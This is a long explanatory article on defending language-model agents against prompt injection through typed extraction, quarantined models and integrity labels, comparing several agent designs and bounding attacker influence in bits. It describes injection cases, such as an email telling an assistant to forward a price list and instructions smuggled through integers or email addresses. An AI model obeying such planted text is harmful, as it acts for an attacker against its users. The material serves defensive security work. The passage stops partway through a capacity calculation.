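# Typed extraction from untrusted text: how much influence it lets through, and whether it justifies a trusted label

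## What does it mean to extract typed values from untrusted text and endorse them?

Typed extraction is a way for an AI agent to use text that nobody has vouched for. One language model reads the text and returns only values of a fixed form, such as a yes or no, a date, or a choice from a list. Another model, which controls what the agent does, receives those values but never the text itself. Endorsing a value means marking it as trusted, so that the agent may act on it as freely as on its user's own words. A system can extract a value without endorsing it.

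### The agent loop and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can call tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, query a database, send a message or make a payment. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

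Suppose a purchasing manager asks such an assistant to find out whether a supplier has confirmed the delivery of some pumps, and for what date, and to save the answer in a note. The assistant calls its email tool, which adds the supplier's message to the conversation. If the message also contains a line telling the assistant to forward the firm's latest price list to an outside address, the model may well do it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an agent reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

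Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data as one undivided string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that joins a prompt *p* to data *d* and evaluates the model on *p‖d*. Nothing stops an adversary from writing instructions into *d*. Developers have tried filtering suspicious text with detectors and training models to be harder to divert, but Jacob and colleagues argue that attackers who adapt to these defences still get through.

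*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning a tool call with significant effects, such as sending money or email. To enforce this, the program must track what the untrusted input has affected.

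### Integrity labels

The standard way to track untrusted data comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security much older than language models. Microsoft's post *Information-flow control*, which covers experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework, describes three steps: label the data, carry the labels over to any data the agent derives from it, and check the labels before each tool call. An integrity label records whether untrusted sources could have influenced a piece of data.

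The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, ordered T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. These ordered labels form a small lattice. When the program combines two pieces of data, it gives the result their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both. So T ⊔ T = T, while T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U. The result is therefore trusted only if every input is trusted.

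The manager's request is labeled T and the supplier's email is labeled U, so adding the email to the conversation makes the whole conversation U. The model reads all of it before writing its next output. Because labels cannot be traced precisely through a language model, the program labels that output U as well. Costa and colleagues permit a consequential tool call only if the join of the labels on the chosen tool and all its arguments is T, so the assistant can no longer send a message or pay a bill. If the manager next asks it to pay an unrelated invoice in the same conversation, the policy blocks that too, because the email is still part of what the model reads when choosing its action.

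The check does not depend on the email's content, so a confirmation from an honest supplier blocks the agent just as an attack would. Retrying does not help either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a formal language for writing agents with built-in labels. It notes that once a tool has tainted the context, the taint "cannot be washed away", and that an agent that fails and retries carries it into the next attempt.

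Costa and colleagues measured how the policy check affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. For a plain agent loop running GPT-4o, the check reduced completion from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, from 93.3% to 20% on Slack tasks, and from 75% to 37% on office tasks. Completion of travel tasks hardly changed, because many of them rely on tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context. The check also cut successful injections from 152 to none. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a better one would recover little of the lost completion, because the policy blocks calls that GPT-4o could already make.

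A person could approve each blocked call, though Microsoft's engineers warn that this scales poorly and wears down the reviewer's attention. The system could also track influence more finely. Costa and colleagues mention work that identifies which messages shaped a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it can sometimes be given a better label. Neither approach changes the delivery date's label, because the date comes from the email and any accurate tracking will mark it untrusted. For the agent to act on the date without asking anyone, somebody has to decide to make an exception.

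### Endorsement and declassification

That exception is called endorsement, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that has influenced it. In the two-label scheme, endorsing a value changes its label from U to T, the reverse of the normal direction.

Endorsement is easy to confuse with declassification, its counterpart for confidentiality, because both deliberately relax a label. Data can carry a confidentiality label (public or secret) alongside its integrity label, which gives four combinations. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, write that declassification relaxes confidentiality policies and endorsement relaxes integrity policies. Declassifying data lets a secret out, while endorsing it lets an outsider's influence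 in.

Their own example needs both. A server holds new data that must stay secret until an embargo ends, and whoever requests the data also supplies the time of the request. If the server accepted that time without checking it, anyone could get the data early by giving a time after the embargo. The program therefore first checks that the claimed time is not in the future. If the check succeeds, the program endorses the time, compares it with the end of the embargo and, if the embargo is over, declassifies the data.

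This is a good endorsement because it establishes that the embargo has ended, which is what the decision depends on. The requester can still lie about the time, but if the claimed time is no later than now and no earlier than the end of the embargo, the embargo must have ended. Checking only that the time was well formed, with hours below 24 and minutes below 60, would have let a requester get past the embargo early by claiming a future time.

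Endorsement changes a value's label and leaves the value as it was, so the justification for the new label has to come from somewhere else. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a password checker that endorses whatever guess it receives. Faulty code elsewhere in the program can pass in the stored password as the guess and let in an attacker who does not know it. The older type systems that the paper criticises accept this program.

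Garby and colleagues apply endorsement to agents in an example similar to the supplier's email. An assistant sorts an incoming message into a category and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The send tool requires a trusted subject, but the category is untrusted because it came from the message. The program therefore maps the category to a small fixed set of tags and endorses the result. The justification is that a sender can only influence which tag is used, not write the subject themselves. Garby and colleagues call the remaining risk insignificant only "depending on the scenario". They also prove that endorsing a value in their language cannot be exploited to leak secrets, but the proof does not cover whether the category is correct.

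### The quarantined model and its schema

Extracting a category or a date from an email requires reading it. If the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, read the email, the whole conversation would become untrusted again. These designs therefore use a separate quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, has no tools and only answers queries. An injection can still take over this model completely, but it can't make the model send the price list anywhere, because the model has no tool for sending it.

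A hijacked quarantined model could still pass the attacker's instructions to the planner if it were allowed to reply in free text. Its answer must therefore fit a schema, a machine-checkable description of the answer's fields, types and permitted values. For the supplier's email, the schema might have a boolean for whether the supplier confirms delivery and three bounded integers for the day, month and year.

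A program can make a model's output fit a schema by constrained decoding, which limits the tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can choose from at each step. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a system that converts the schema into a grammar. After every token, the inference engine works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Once the model has written the name of the boolean field and a colon, for example, it can write only tokens that lead to "true" or "false", apart from spacing. OpenAI also trained the model to follow complicated schemas. Training alone brought it to 93% on the company's benchmark, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

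The gap between 93% and 100% matters more for security than its size suggests, because an attacker would aim for the remaining 7%. The mask is also applied outside the model, so even if an injection fully controls the model, the tokens it would need to write a sentence of instructions are unavailable.

OpenAI lists three exceptions to the guarantee, in which the output may not fit the schema: the model refuses the request, the output stops early (for instance at a length limit), or the model requests several tool calls in parallel. A refusal arrives as free text, and a program that passed it to the planner would undo the protection the schema provides. Support for schemas also varies. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested popular constrained-decoding tools on 9,558 real-world schemas and found coverage as low as 50%. A boolean and three small integers should cause no trouble, but a designer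 has to confirm that the engine enforces every restriction in the schema or validate the output afterwards.

And the guarantee concerns form only. OpenAI states plainly that the model may still make mistakes within the values. Several recent measurements show how far apart the two can be:

- Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding brought every model to 100% schema validity, up from as low as 78.6%. Content errors remained. One model had to write an email and produced the body "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which fitted the schema and got full marks from a scorer that counted only whether the fields were present.
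- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested tool calls. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already well formed, adding a schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.
- *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can even hurt very small models, by taking away the room they need to work a problem out. It names the worrying outcome as "wrong answer, valid schema".

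Larger models make fewer such errors, and the largest in Chavan's test made almost none. But all of these errors occurred on inputs that nobody had written to deceive. Whoever wrote the supplier's email may want the answer to be wrong, and no mask can block a false "true" while allowing a correct one.

### Can it carry an instruction, and who chose it?

Suppose the quarantined model reads the email and returns "true" and 14 November, and the assistant saves the note "delivery confirmed, 14 November". Whether the note is safe to rely on depends on which of two things "safe" means.

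Jacob and colleagues build their defence on extracted values being unable to carry instructions. An integer, a floating-point number or a boolean cannot express a command, and an enum (a choice from a fixed list) can express only what the designer put on the list. They also cap the length of arrays, since a long enough run of numbers could spell out a message for the planner to decode. The defence depends on the types being narrow. OpenAI's sample schema for extracting action items from meeting notes declares the due date as a string, which can hold "14 November" but can also hold "forward the price list", an instruction that the three bounded integers could not hold.

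*Could the attacker have chosen the value?* The answer is nearly always yes. Whoever wrote the email can use prompt injection to make the quarantined model return any date that the schema permits. Usually they don't need to, because they can just write that the pumps will arrive on 14 November when they know that the pumps will not. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead a model with false inputs from their threat model, reasoning that these do not alter the task the model is performing. That is a fair way to define prompt injection, but it means that their guarantee covers only the question about instructions.

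How much this matters depends on what the value is used for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that asks an isolated model whether each file contains an invoice, then emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker who writes a malicious file can only get it marked as an invoice, and could have done the same by supplying a real one. Costa and colleagues use a boolean to record whether an email asks for a meeting, and are willing to let the agent create a calendar entry based on it, because a boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to an injection. A wrong answer does little harm in either case, but it would be expensive if the manager's firm hired a crane for 14 November because of the note.

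Microsoft's engineers write that constrained decoding can extract "sanitized information" from untrusted data. "Sanitized" is accurate if the concern is hidden instructions. But an integrity label records influence, and the email's author determined every value in the note, so the note is untrusted under the join rule. A note with only a boolean and a date can't carry hidden instructions, but that doesn't justify marking it trusted.

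## How do agent designs pass typed values to the planner?

Five published designs let an agent use text that its planner never reads. In some of them the planner reads an answer extracted from the text, while in others it passes the answer from one tool to another without seeing it. An attacker who chose the answer can influence different things in each case.

### Opaque variables

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, introduced the split between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In his design, the planner takes input only from trusted sources, chiefly the user, while a quarantined model reads everything else and might "go rogue at any moment". A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and keeps their contents away from the planner.

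Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner requests the email and names the result $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing the planner its text. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller puts the email's text into that model's prompt, stores the answer as $VAR2, and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. When the planner requests that $VAR2 be displayed, the controller shows the summary to the user but not to the planner.

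These opaque variables need no schema. The summary can be free text, even if it contains hidden instructions, because the planner never reads it. For the same reason, the planner can't base any decision on the email's content.

Willison's 2023 post allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the program can check that the output is exactly one of them and then show it to the planner. Newer designs rely on this kind of enum, but later accounts of the Dual LLM pattern tend to leave it out. Jacob and colleagues, for example, describe a version in which the quarantined model can answer only with opaque variables.

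The pattern has no integrity labels. The controller keeps untrusted text away from the planner, but when the planner uses a variable in a tool call, nothing checks where the variable's content came from.

### A plan written before anyone reads the email

Researchers at Google DeepMind showed how an attacker could exploit that gap, in an example that Willison (2025) retells in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the planner has the quarantined model extract the address into a variable and passes the variable to the email tool. Anyone who can write in the notes can inject an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The planner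 still carries out the user's plan, but the document goes to the attacker.

DeepMind's CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) keeps the two models but changes the form of the plan. The planner receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a program in a restricted version of Python. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program fetches the email, gets the address from the quarantined model and sends the reminder. The call to the quarantined model includes a schema that requires the answer to be an email address. The planner writes the whole program, including the schema, before the system reads any untrusted text, so nothing in the email can add or remove a call.

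A custom interpreter then runs the program and attaches tags, which the DeepMind researchers call capabilities, to every variable. The tags record where the data came from and who may read it, and they carry over to anything the program computes from that data. The address extracted from the email is therefore tagged as coming from an outside source, like the email itself. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. It sends the message if the address is already trusted under the user's policies, and otherwise the system can ask the user.

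The type contributes very little to this defence. An attacker's address is as well formed as Bob's, so the schema accepts both, and only the tag and the policy prevent the document from being sent to the attacker. CaMeL thus addresses the question of who chose the value, which the Dual LLM pattern left open, but someone has to write and maintain the policies.

### Hiding, querying and inspecting

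A program written in advance suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. It combines opaque variables with integrity labels, and its first mechanism determines what to hide.

When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label ℓ of each part with the label ℓσ of the conversation so far. If adding the part would raise the conversation's label (ℓ ⋢ ℓσ), the program moves the part into a new variable, and the conversation keeps its old label. The program also compares labels inside lists and objects. A list of emails with trusted timestamps and untrusted subject lines therefore reaches the planner with the timestamps readable and each subject replaced by a variable name.

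When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the program swaps in the stored value together with its label. The call and its arguments can then have different labels. For example, the planner may have chosen the tool in a trusted conversation, while one argument comes from a stranger. A policy for sending messages can therefore require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body, such as the result of a web search.

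FIDES has two tools that give access to a variable's contents. With *query_llm*, the planner sends a question, one or more variables and a schema to a quarantined model. Constrained decoding enforces the schema, and the answer goes into another variable. The answer's integrity label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of all variables in the query. FIDES can also record the answer's type in the label, which lets a policy treat an untrusted boolean differently from an untrusted string. The second tool, *inspect*, puts a variable's contents into the conversation, whose label becomes the join of its previous label and the variable's label.

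Extracting an answer and reading it are therefore separate steps. Costa and colleagues use both in a task where the user asks the agent to read the top three emails, check whether any asks for a meeting and, if so, create the calendar event. One email proposes Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie.

1. The planner calls *read_emails*. The program stores the untrusted emails in a variable.
2. The planner calls *query_llm* on that variable, asks whether there is a meeting request and specifies a boolean answer. The program stores the answer in a second variable.
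3. The planner calls *inspect* on the second variable and reads "true". Had it read "false", it would have stopped here.
4. The planner calls *query_llm* on the emails again, this time to extract the event details in the format that the calendar tool expects. They go into a third variable.
5. The planner calls *set_event* with the third variable. It never reads the day, the time or the names.

A basic agent would have read all three emails before using the calendar. A planner without *inspect* couldn't do the task because it couldn't find out whether there was a meeting to add.

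Strictly speaking, the plan still breaks the rule that a tool call should rest only on trusted input, since step 3 brought an untrusted value into the conversation. Costa and colleagues relax the rule for a boolean. That covers the planner's decision to create an event, but the event details are also untrusted, and they contain far more information than one yes or no. The rule in this example applies only to what the planner had read when it chose the tool, so the details go unchecked. The stricter policy from their paper, which requires every argument to be trusted, would block step 5. Costa and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that summarizes emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email may instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and to prevent that, a designer has to restrict the arguments as well.

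Costa and colleagues suggest that, instead of a boolean, the planner could ask for an enum of three tasks: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. One query then covers several kinds of message, but whoever writes the email can choose which of the three tasks the agent does.

The hiding rule hides a result only if the result would raise the conversation's label. If the only labels were T and U, inspecting a single untrusted boolean would make the conversation U, and the next untrusted email would then appear in full because its label would no longer be higher than the conversation's. An implementation therefore has to either distinguish a conversation that has taken in one boolean from one that has taken in an email, or hide untrusted text whatever the conversation's label. Costa and colleagues did not test this part of the design, since they left constrained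 decoding out of their AgentDojo runs.

### Fields fixed in advance

In FIDES, the planner writes a schema whenever it needs an answer. In type-directed privilege separation, developed by Jacob and colleagues, the application's designer fixes the fields before the agent runs. The quarantined model fills them in with numbers, booleans and enums, and the model provider's structured-output feature enforces the format. The planner reads all the completed fields, which Jacob and colleagues together call a handoff. The quarantined model can also set opaque variables. If the handoff is empty, the design is the same as ordinary privilege separation, in which the planner learns nothing from the text.

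The undefended version of their shopping agent uses one prompt to turn the user's request into a search query and another to navigate the shop by choosing actions such as "next page" or "buy now". The first prompt contains only the user's words, but the second has to include item pages, which contain reviews that anyone can write. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product, from 0 to 10, and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives these numbers instead of the review's text, even if the review tells the agent to ignore its instructions and buy the item.

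The planner can weigh those numbers against the user's request, but it doesn't receive the reasons behind them. A low score could mean that the product broke or that the parcel arrived late, and the user may care about only one of the two. A designer who foresees this can add a field for the reason, but the planner can't add one during the task.

For a bug-fixing agent, the typed values direct the planner to code it can inspect. The agent reads reports that outsiders file on GitHub, and in Jacob and colleagues' example a report about an insecure hash function also asks for a new file called backdoor.py. If the planner received only opaque variables, it would have to guess which bug to fix in a repository that may hold thousands of files. Instead, it receives the filename, the line number and the type of bug. The line number is an integer and the type of bug can be an enum. The filename would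 have to be an enum too, presumably built from the repository's own list of files, because an arbitrary filename is just a string. The planner can then open the code and look for the fault itself. A false report may still waste its time on a file with no fault, but the planner can check the report against the code, which it cannot do with the review scores.

In the third case study, a calendar scheduling agent, the planner must also base its decisions on untrusted data.

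A handoff has no integrity label. Once a value has the right type, the planner may use it as freely as anything the user typed. In information-flow control, this is an endorsement, but the system doesn't record it, so no later policy can distinguish a review score from a number in the user's request.

### Questions about a masked web page

An email tool has a fixed interface, so a planner can decide how to use it without reading any email. A web agent, however, has to look at the page to know what it can click, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with comments from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner that must write its whole plan in advance would have to do so without seeing the page.

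In one design, the site's owner marks the page elements that hold content the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews or third-party listings. Before the agent sees the page, a script hides each marked element and shows a placeholder with an identifier, such as "merchant-name:3". The layout, the menus and the owner's own text stay visible. If the owner has marked nothing, a language model can propose which elements to hide. It works from a copy of the page in which a program has replaced each piece of text with its length, so an injection in a comment can't make the model leave that comment visible.

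To learn something about a hidden element, the planner sends a quarantined model the element's identifier, a question in ordinary English, a return type and any constraints on the answer. The type can be a boolean, an integer, a floating-point number, a date or an enum. Numbers need a minimum and a maximum, and an enum needs a list of at most ten options. The planner may query each element at most five times per task, and its system prompt forbids using enums to guess unknown names or spell out hidden text letter by letter.

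In this design, the quarantined model first writes one to three sentences of reasoning, then an answer on a new line. The program discards the reasoning, parses the answer and forwards it only if it fits the type. Because the design doesn't use constrained decoding to enforce the type, the model keeps the room to reason that, according to *The Constraint Tax*, a rigid schema can take away from very small models. But security then depends entirely on the parser. If the parser accepted any line beginning with "true" and forwarded the whole line, an attacker could add instructions after that word.

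Nikolić and colleagues present their design as a generalization of the Berkeley one, because the planner can ask any question about any hidden element and choose the answer's type as it asks. For example, it can ask whether a reviewer liked the shoes, then ask whether the same review says they run small. But nobody vets an enum's options beforehand, unlike in Jacob and colleagues' design, where the designer does. The safety of the options therefore depends on the planner having read only trusted text and typed answers. An attacker who chooses those answers can also steer which questions the planner asks next.

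Some tasks need free text, such as the name of the person who has contributed most to a project. The planner may request a string after declaring such a task unsolvable. The user then endorses the string by reviewing the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before the planner reads anything. Typed answers reach the planner without this review and carry no label. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the quarantined model return a wrong value of the right type, and they suggest adding action policies like those in CaMeL and FIDES.

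### The default label in Microsoft's Agent Framework

FIDES is also the only one of the five with a version in a major vendor's toolkit. In May 2026, Microsoft added it as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature, states that whatever the quarantined model returns is labeled untrusted. The framework's documentation states the same and adds that this output goes back into the store of hidden variables.

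Under the default settings, the framework replaces the supplier's email from the earlier example with a reference as soon as the tool returns it, whatever the conversation's label. The agent then calls *quarantined_llm* with a question and the reference, and the framework labels the quarantined model's answer untrusted and stores it. If the agent opens the answer with *inspect_variable*, the framework logs the access, and its combining rule makes the conversation untrusted. From then on, the framework blocks any tool whose developer has declared that it does not accept untrusted input, or asks the user to approve the call if the developer has chosen that setting.

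A "true" from the quarantined model gets no special treatment here. The documented *quarantined_llm* call takes a prompt and a list of variables but no schema, and the example in the documentation asks for a summary in two sentences. The labels record integrity and confidentiality, with no place for a type. A developer who wants to allow a calendar entry on the strength of one boolean, as in Costa and colleagues' walkthrough, has two blunter options:

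- The developer can put the calendar tool on the list of tools that may run in an untrusted conversation. The tool will then also run after the agent has read a whole email.
- The developer can wrap the extraction in a tool of their own that declares its output trusted, which overrides the label the framework would have worked out from the inputs. Microsoft recommends such declarations for tools that fetch data, and not for tools that transform data which already has a label.

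Microsoft's announcement describes the output of tools with no declared label as trusted, but its documentation gives untrusted as the default. Developers should check which default their installed version uses, because if it is trusted, forgetting to label the email tool would let the supplier's text reach the planner as trusted.

The documentation also recommends a cheaper model for the quarantined role. The CaMeL paper likewise says a smaller model should suffice, since extracting data is easier than planning. That model could run on the user's own machine, which would keep private data from the planner's provider. But in Chavan's tests, small models often put wrong content into valid fields, and in these designs the small model is the only one that reads the email.

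### Values the planner reads and values it passes on

| Design | Who writes the schema | What enforces it | Does the planner read the answer? | Label on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Developer, for fixed categories only | Check on the finished output | Only a validated category | None |
| CaMeL | Planner, before any untrusted text arrives | Type named in the query | No | Tags for origin and permitted readers |
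| FIDES | Planner, at each query | Constrained decoding | Only through *inspect* | Untrusted, with the type |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Designer, in advance | Structured outputs | Yes | None |
| Untrusted content masking | Planner, at each query | Parser | Yes | None |
| Agent Framework | No schema in the documented call | Nothing | Only through *inspect_variable* | Untrusted |

A value can change the plan if the planner reads it, but only an argument to a tool call if the planner passes it on unread. In the DeepMind example, the planner had settled the steps without seeing the address, so the attacker could change the recipient of one email but could not make the assistant send a second email or delete a file. In the other two examples, the planner reads the values. The review scores affect whether the shopping agent buys or keeps looking, and the boolean in the meeting task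 determines whether the calendar tool runs.

Values the planner reads need a narrow type, but values it only passes on can be free text without endangering the planner. This is why FIDES can put a full set of event details into a calendar. Values passed on still need a policy on the argument, and a narrow type is a poor substitute because an attacker's address can also be well-formed. Free text also remains dangerous to whatever reads it next, which is why Willison warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another.

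How often a planner has to read depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data turn out to be. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and S(d) the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are in state d. The task is data independent if

⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅.

Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague meets this condition because the same two calls work for any emails. The meeting task fails it because an inbox without a meeting request requires a different sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks depended on the data in this sense, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. A planner could therefore handle many tasks without reading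 any extracted value.

Not every design lets the planner use a value without reading it. In untrusted content masking, the quarantined model's answer goes straight to the planner, so the planner has to read an account number even if it only needs to type it into a payment form. It can, however, click a placeholder that serves as a link or button without reading the text behind it.

If a plan is written as code and contains an *if* statement that tests an extracted boolean, the boolean decides which branch runs even though the planner never reads it. The attacker can then choose between branches, but only those the planner wrote before any untrusted text arrived. A planner that reads the boolean during the task writes its next step afterwards, so it is not limited to branches written in advance.

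Whether the planner has to read the supplier's values depends on the purchasing manager's request. If the manager wants only a note of what the supplier wrote, the planner can pass both the confirmation and the date to the note tool unread. If the manager asks the assistant to hire a crane for the delivery day once the supplier has confirmed, the planner has to read the confirmation, though it can still pass on the date unread. The supplier then controls whether the firm hires a crane and for which day. A check on the arguments would catch the untrusted date. But if the manager had named the day in the request, every argument would be trusted, even though the planner would still be hiring the crane because the supplier's confirmation was "true".

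## How many bits can an attacker send through a schema?

If the planner hires a crane because the supplier's confirmation came back "true", the supplier has decided which of two options the planner takes. A schema that permits more answers lets the supplier decide among more options, up to the number of permitted answers.

### The log₂(n) bound

Suppose the quarantined model can return any of n answers, and nothing else about the email reaches the planner. Whoever wrote the email can at most choose which answer the model returns. If the answers are equally likely, that choice carries one bit when there are two answers, two bits when there are four, and log₂(n) bits in general.

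This limit holds however the quarantined model behaves. Let X be the text that the attacker writes and Y the answer that reaches the planner. The information that Y carries about X is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the answer before seeing the text, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. H(Y) is at most log₂(n), which it reaches when all n answers are equally likely. Since H(Y | X) is never negative, I(X; Y) can't exceed log₂(n).

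The channel capacity is the highest I(X; Y) that the attacker can achieve by varying the text. If an injection can make the quarantined model return any of the n permitted answers, the capacity is log₂(n) bits. A model that sometimes ignores injections has a lower capacity, but nobody can predict how much lower, so a designer who wants a guarantee should use log₂(n).

When a schema has several fields and permits every combination of their values, the numbers of possible values multiply and the bits add. The supplier's schema has a boolean, which carries 1 bit, and a date. If the date must fall within a ten-year range, it has about 3,652 possible values, or 11.8 bits. The whole schema then permits 2 × 3,652 = 7,304 answers, or 12.8 bits. If the schema rules out nonsensical answers by allowing a date only when the boolean is "true", there are 3,653 possible answers and the capacity drops to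 11.8 bits.

Bits add up across queries in the same way. If the planner makes k queries with n permitted answers each, there are nᵏ possible sequences of answers, so a sequence carries at most k·log₂(n) bits. This limit holds even if the planner chooses each query after reading the previous answer, as long as no query permits more than n answers.

### Influence as a measured quantity

Newsome, McCamant and Song proposed a measure of this kind of influence in 2009, long before anyone built agents on language models, for programs that process an attacker's input. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) describes this measure, quantitative influence, as the logarithm of the number of values that a variable can take, which is the log₂(n) bound applied to a variable inside a program.

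Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* uses a closely related measure called contamination, the number of bits a user can learn about the untrusted inputs by seeing only the trusted inputs and outputs. It mirrors leakage, which measures how much secret information reaches public outputs. In the paper's simplest example, a program outputs the exclusive or of an untrusted bit and a trusted bit, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted bit from the output, so the contamination is one bit. In an agent, the planner is the user, the email is the untrusted input and the extracted answer is the output. Contamination measures how much the email influenced the answer, while an integrity label records only that it did.

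Contamination measures influence whether or not it does any damage. Clarkson and Schneider use a separate measure, suppression, for how much information about the correct output is lost. A supplier who gets a false "true" past the quarantined model causes both contamination and suppression.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that adding up repeated runs can overstate the total. In their example, a user reads the last bit of an untrusted number and then, in a second run, the last two bits. Counted separately, the runs come to 1 + 2 = 3 bits, but the user has learned only two, because the second run includes the bit from the first. When an agent repeats a question in different words, however, the planner may well get new information each time, because a hijacked quarantined model can return "true" for one wording and "false" for another. A designer can count the repeat as zero bits only if the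 program recognises an identical question and returns the stored answer.

Actual flow can also fall below the limit. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) gives the example of a login program that reports whether a guess matches the password. With four equally likely passwords, the program leaks 0.81 bits on average, because it usually reports a mismatch, which rules out only one password. By another common measure, based on the chance of guessing the password in one try, it leaks exactly one bit. Neither figure exceeds the limit of log₂(2) = 1 bit. The password in this example wasn't chosen to send a message, but an attacker who writes an email can choose its text so that both answers are equally likely, in which case a boolean carries one full bit.

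The same paper shows that checking whether a program's information flow stays below a given limit is PSPACE-hard, even when the program has only boolean variables, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. With a schema, the designer can bound the flow by counting the permitted answers, without analysing the language model.

Counting bits, though, treats all values as equally dangerous. Lacombe and Bardin describe a program with two bugs that can overflow a 256-byte buffer. One lets the attacker choose any of 40 enormous sizes, all of which crash the program. The other lets the attacker choose any of the 40 sizes from 257 to 296 and overwrite a return address to take control of the program. Both choices carry log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 bits, so Lacombe and Bardin propose weighting each value by the threat it poses. One bit in a typed answer may likewise decide something trivial or something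 serious.

### Capacities of common types

The table gives the capacity of one answer of each type.

| Field | Permitted answers | Capacity in bits | What the planner could read in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 | Yes or no |
| Review score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 | A score |
| Date within ten years | 3,652 | 11.8 | A day |
| 32-bit integer | 4,294,967,296 | 32 | A number |
| Unbounded integer | No limit | No limit | A number, or text in a numeric code |
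| Email address with a fixed domain and a 64-character local part in 38 symbols | 38⁶⁴ | 336 | Words |

Jacob and colleagues allow any integer to reach the planner, but a long enough integer can encode free text. At two digits per character, a 44-digit number can encode "forward the price list". The planner would have to decode the number to get the text, as it would with a long array of numbers. The remedy is to set a minimum and a maximum for every number, as Nikolić and colleagues do in their design.

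An attacker can write words in the local part of an email address, which is everything before the @ sign, so the message needs no decoding. If the local part can use 26 letters, ten digits, a hyphen and an underscore, each character carries log₂(38) = 5.25 bits, and 64 characters carry 336 bits. The local part "forward-the-price-list-to-the-sender-of-this-email" takes 50 characters, and a validator that checks only the format will accept it.

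Filenames, web addresses and people's names have the same weakness. Checking their format does little to protect a planner that reads them. The program should keep the string in an opaque variable, as CaMeL does with Bob's address, or have the quarantined model choose from a list that the attacker didn't write.

Eleven 32-bit integers carry 352 bits, slightly more than the email address, but the planner receives only eleven numbers. The bit count limits how much an attacker could convey to a reader who knows the code, but it doesn't predict whether a planner would decode the numbers or obey the decoded message.

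### The bug-fixing handoff

A realistic schema can have a large capacity even when every field looks harmless. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads a bug report and fills in a category, the scope of the fix and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region has a role (such as "region suspected to contain the bug"), a file number, and a first and last line.

The schema offers 52 categories, three scopes and eight roles. The size of the repository and the number of regions vary, so assume 4,096 files, line numbers up to 1,024 and five regions. The capacity is then:

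- log₂(52) = 5.7 bits for the category.
- log₂(3) = 1.6 bits for the scope.
- 3 + 12 + 10 + 10 = 35 bits for each region, from its role, file and two line numbers, which makes 175 bits for five regions.

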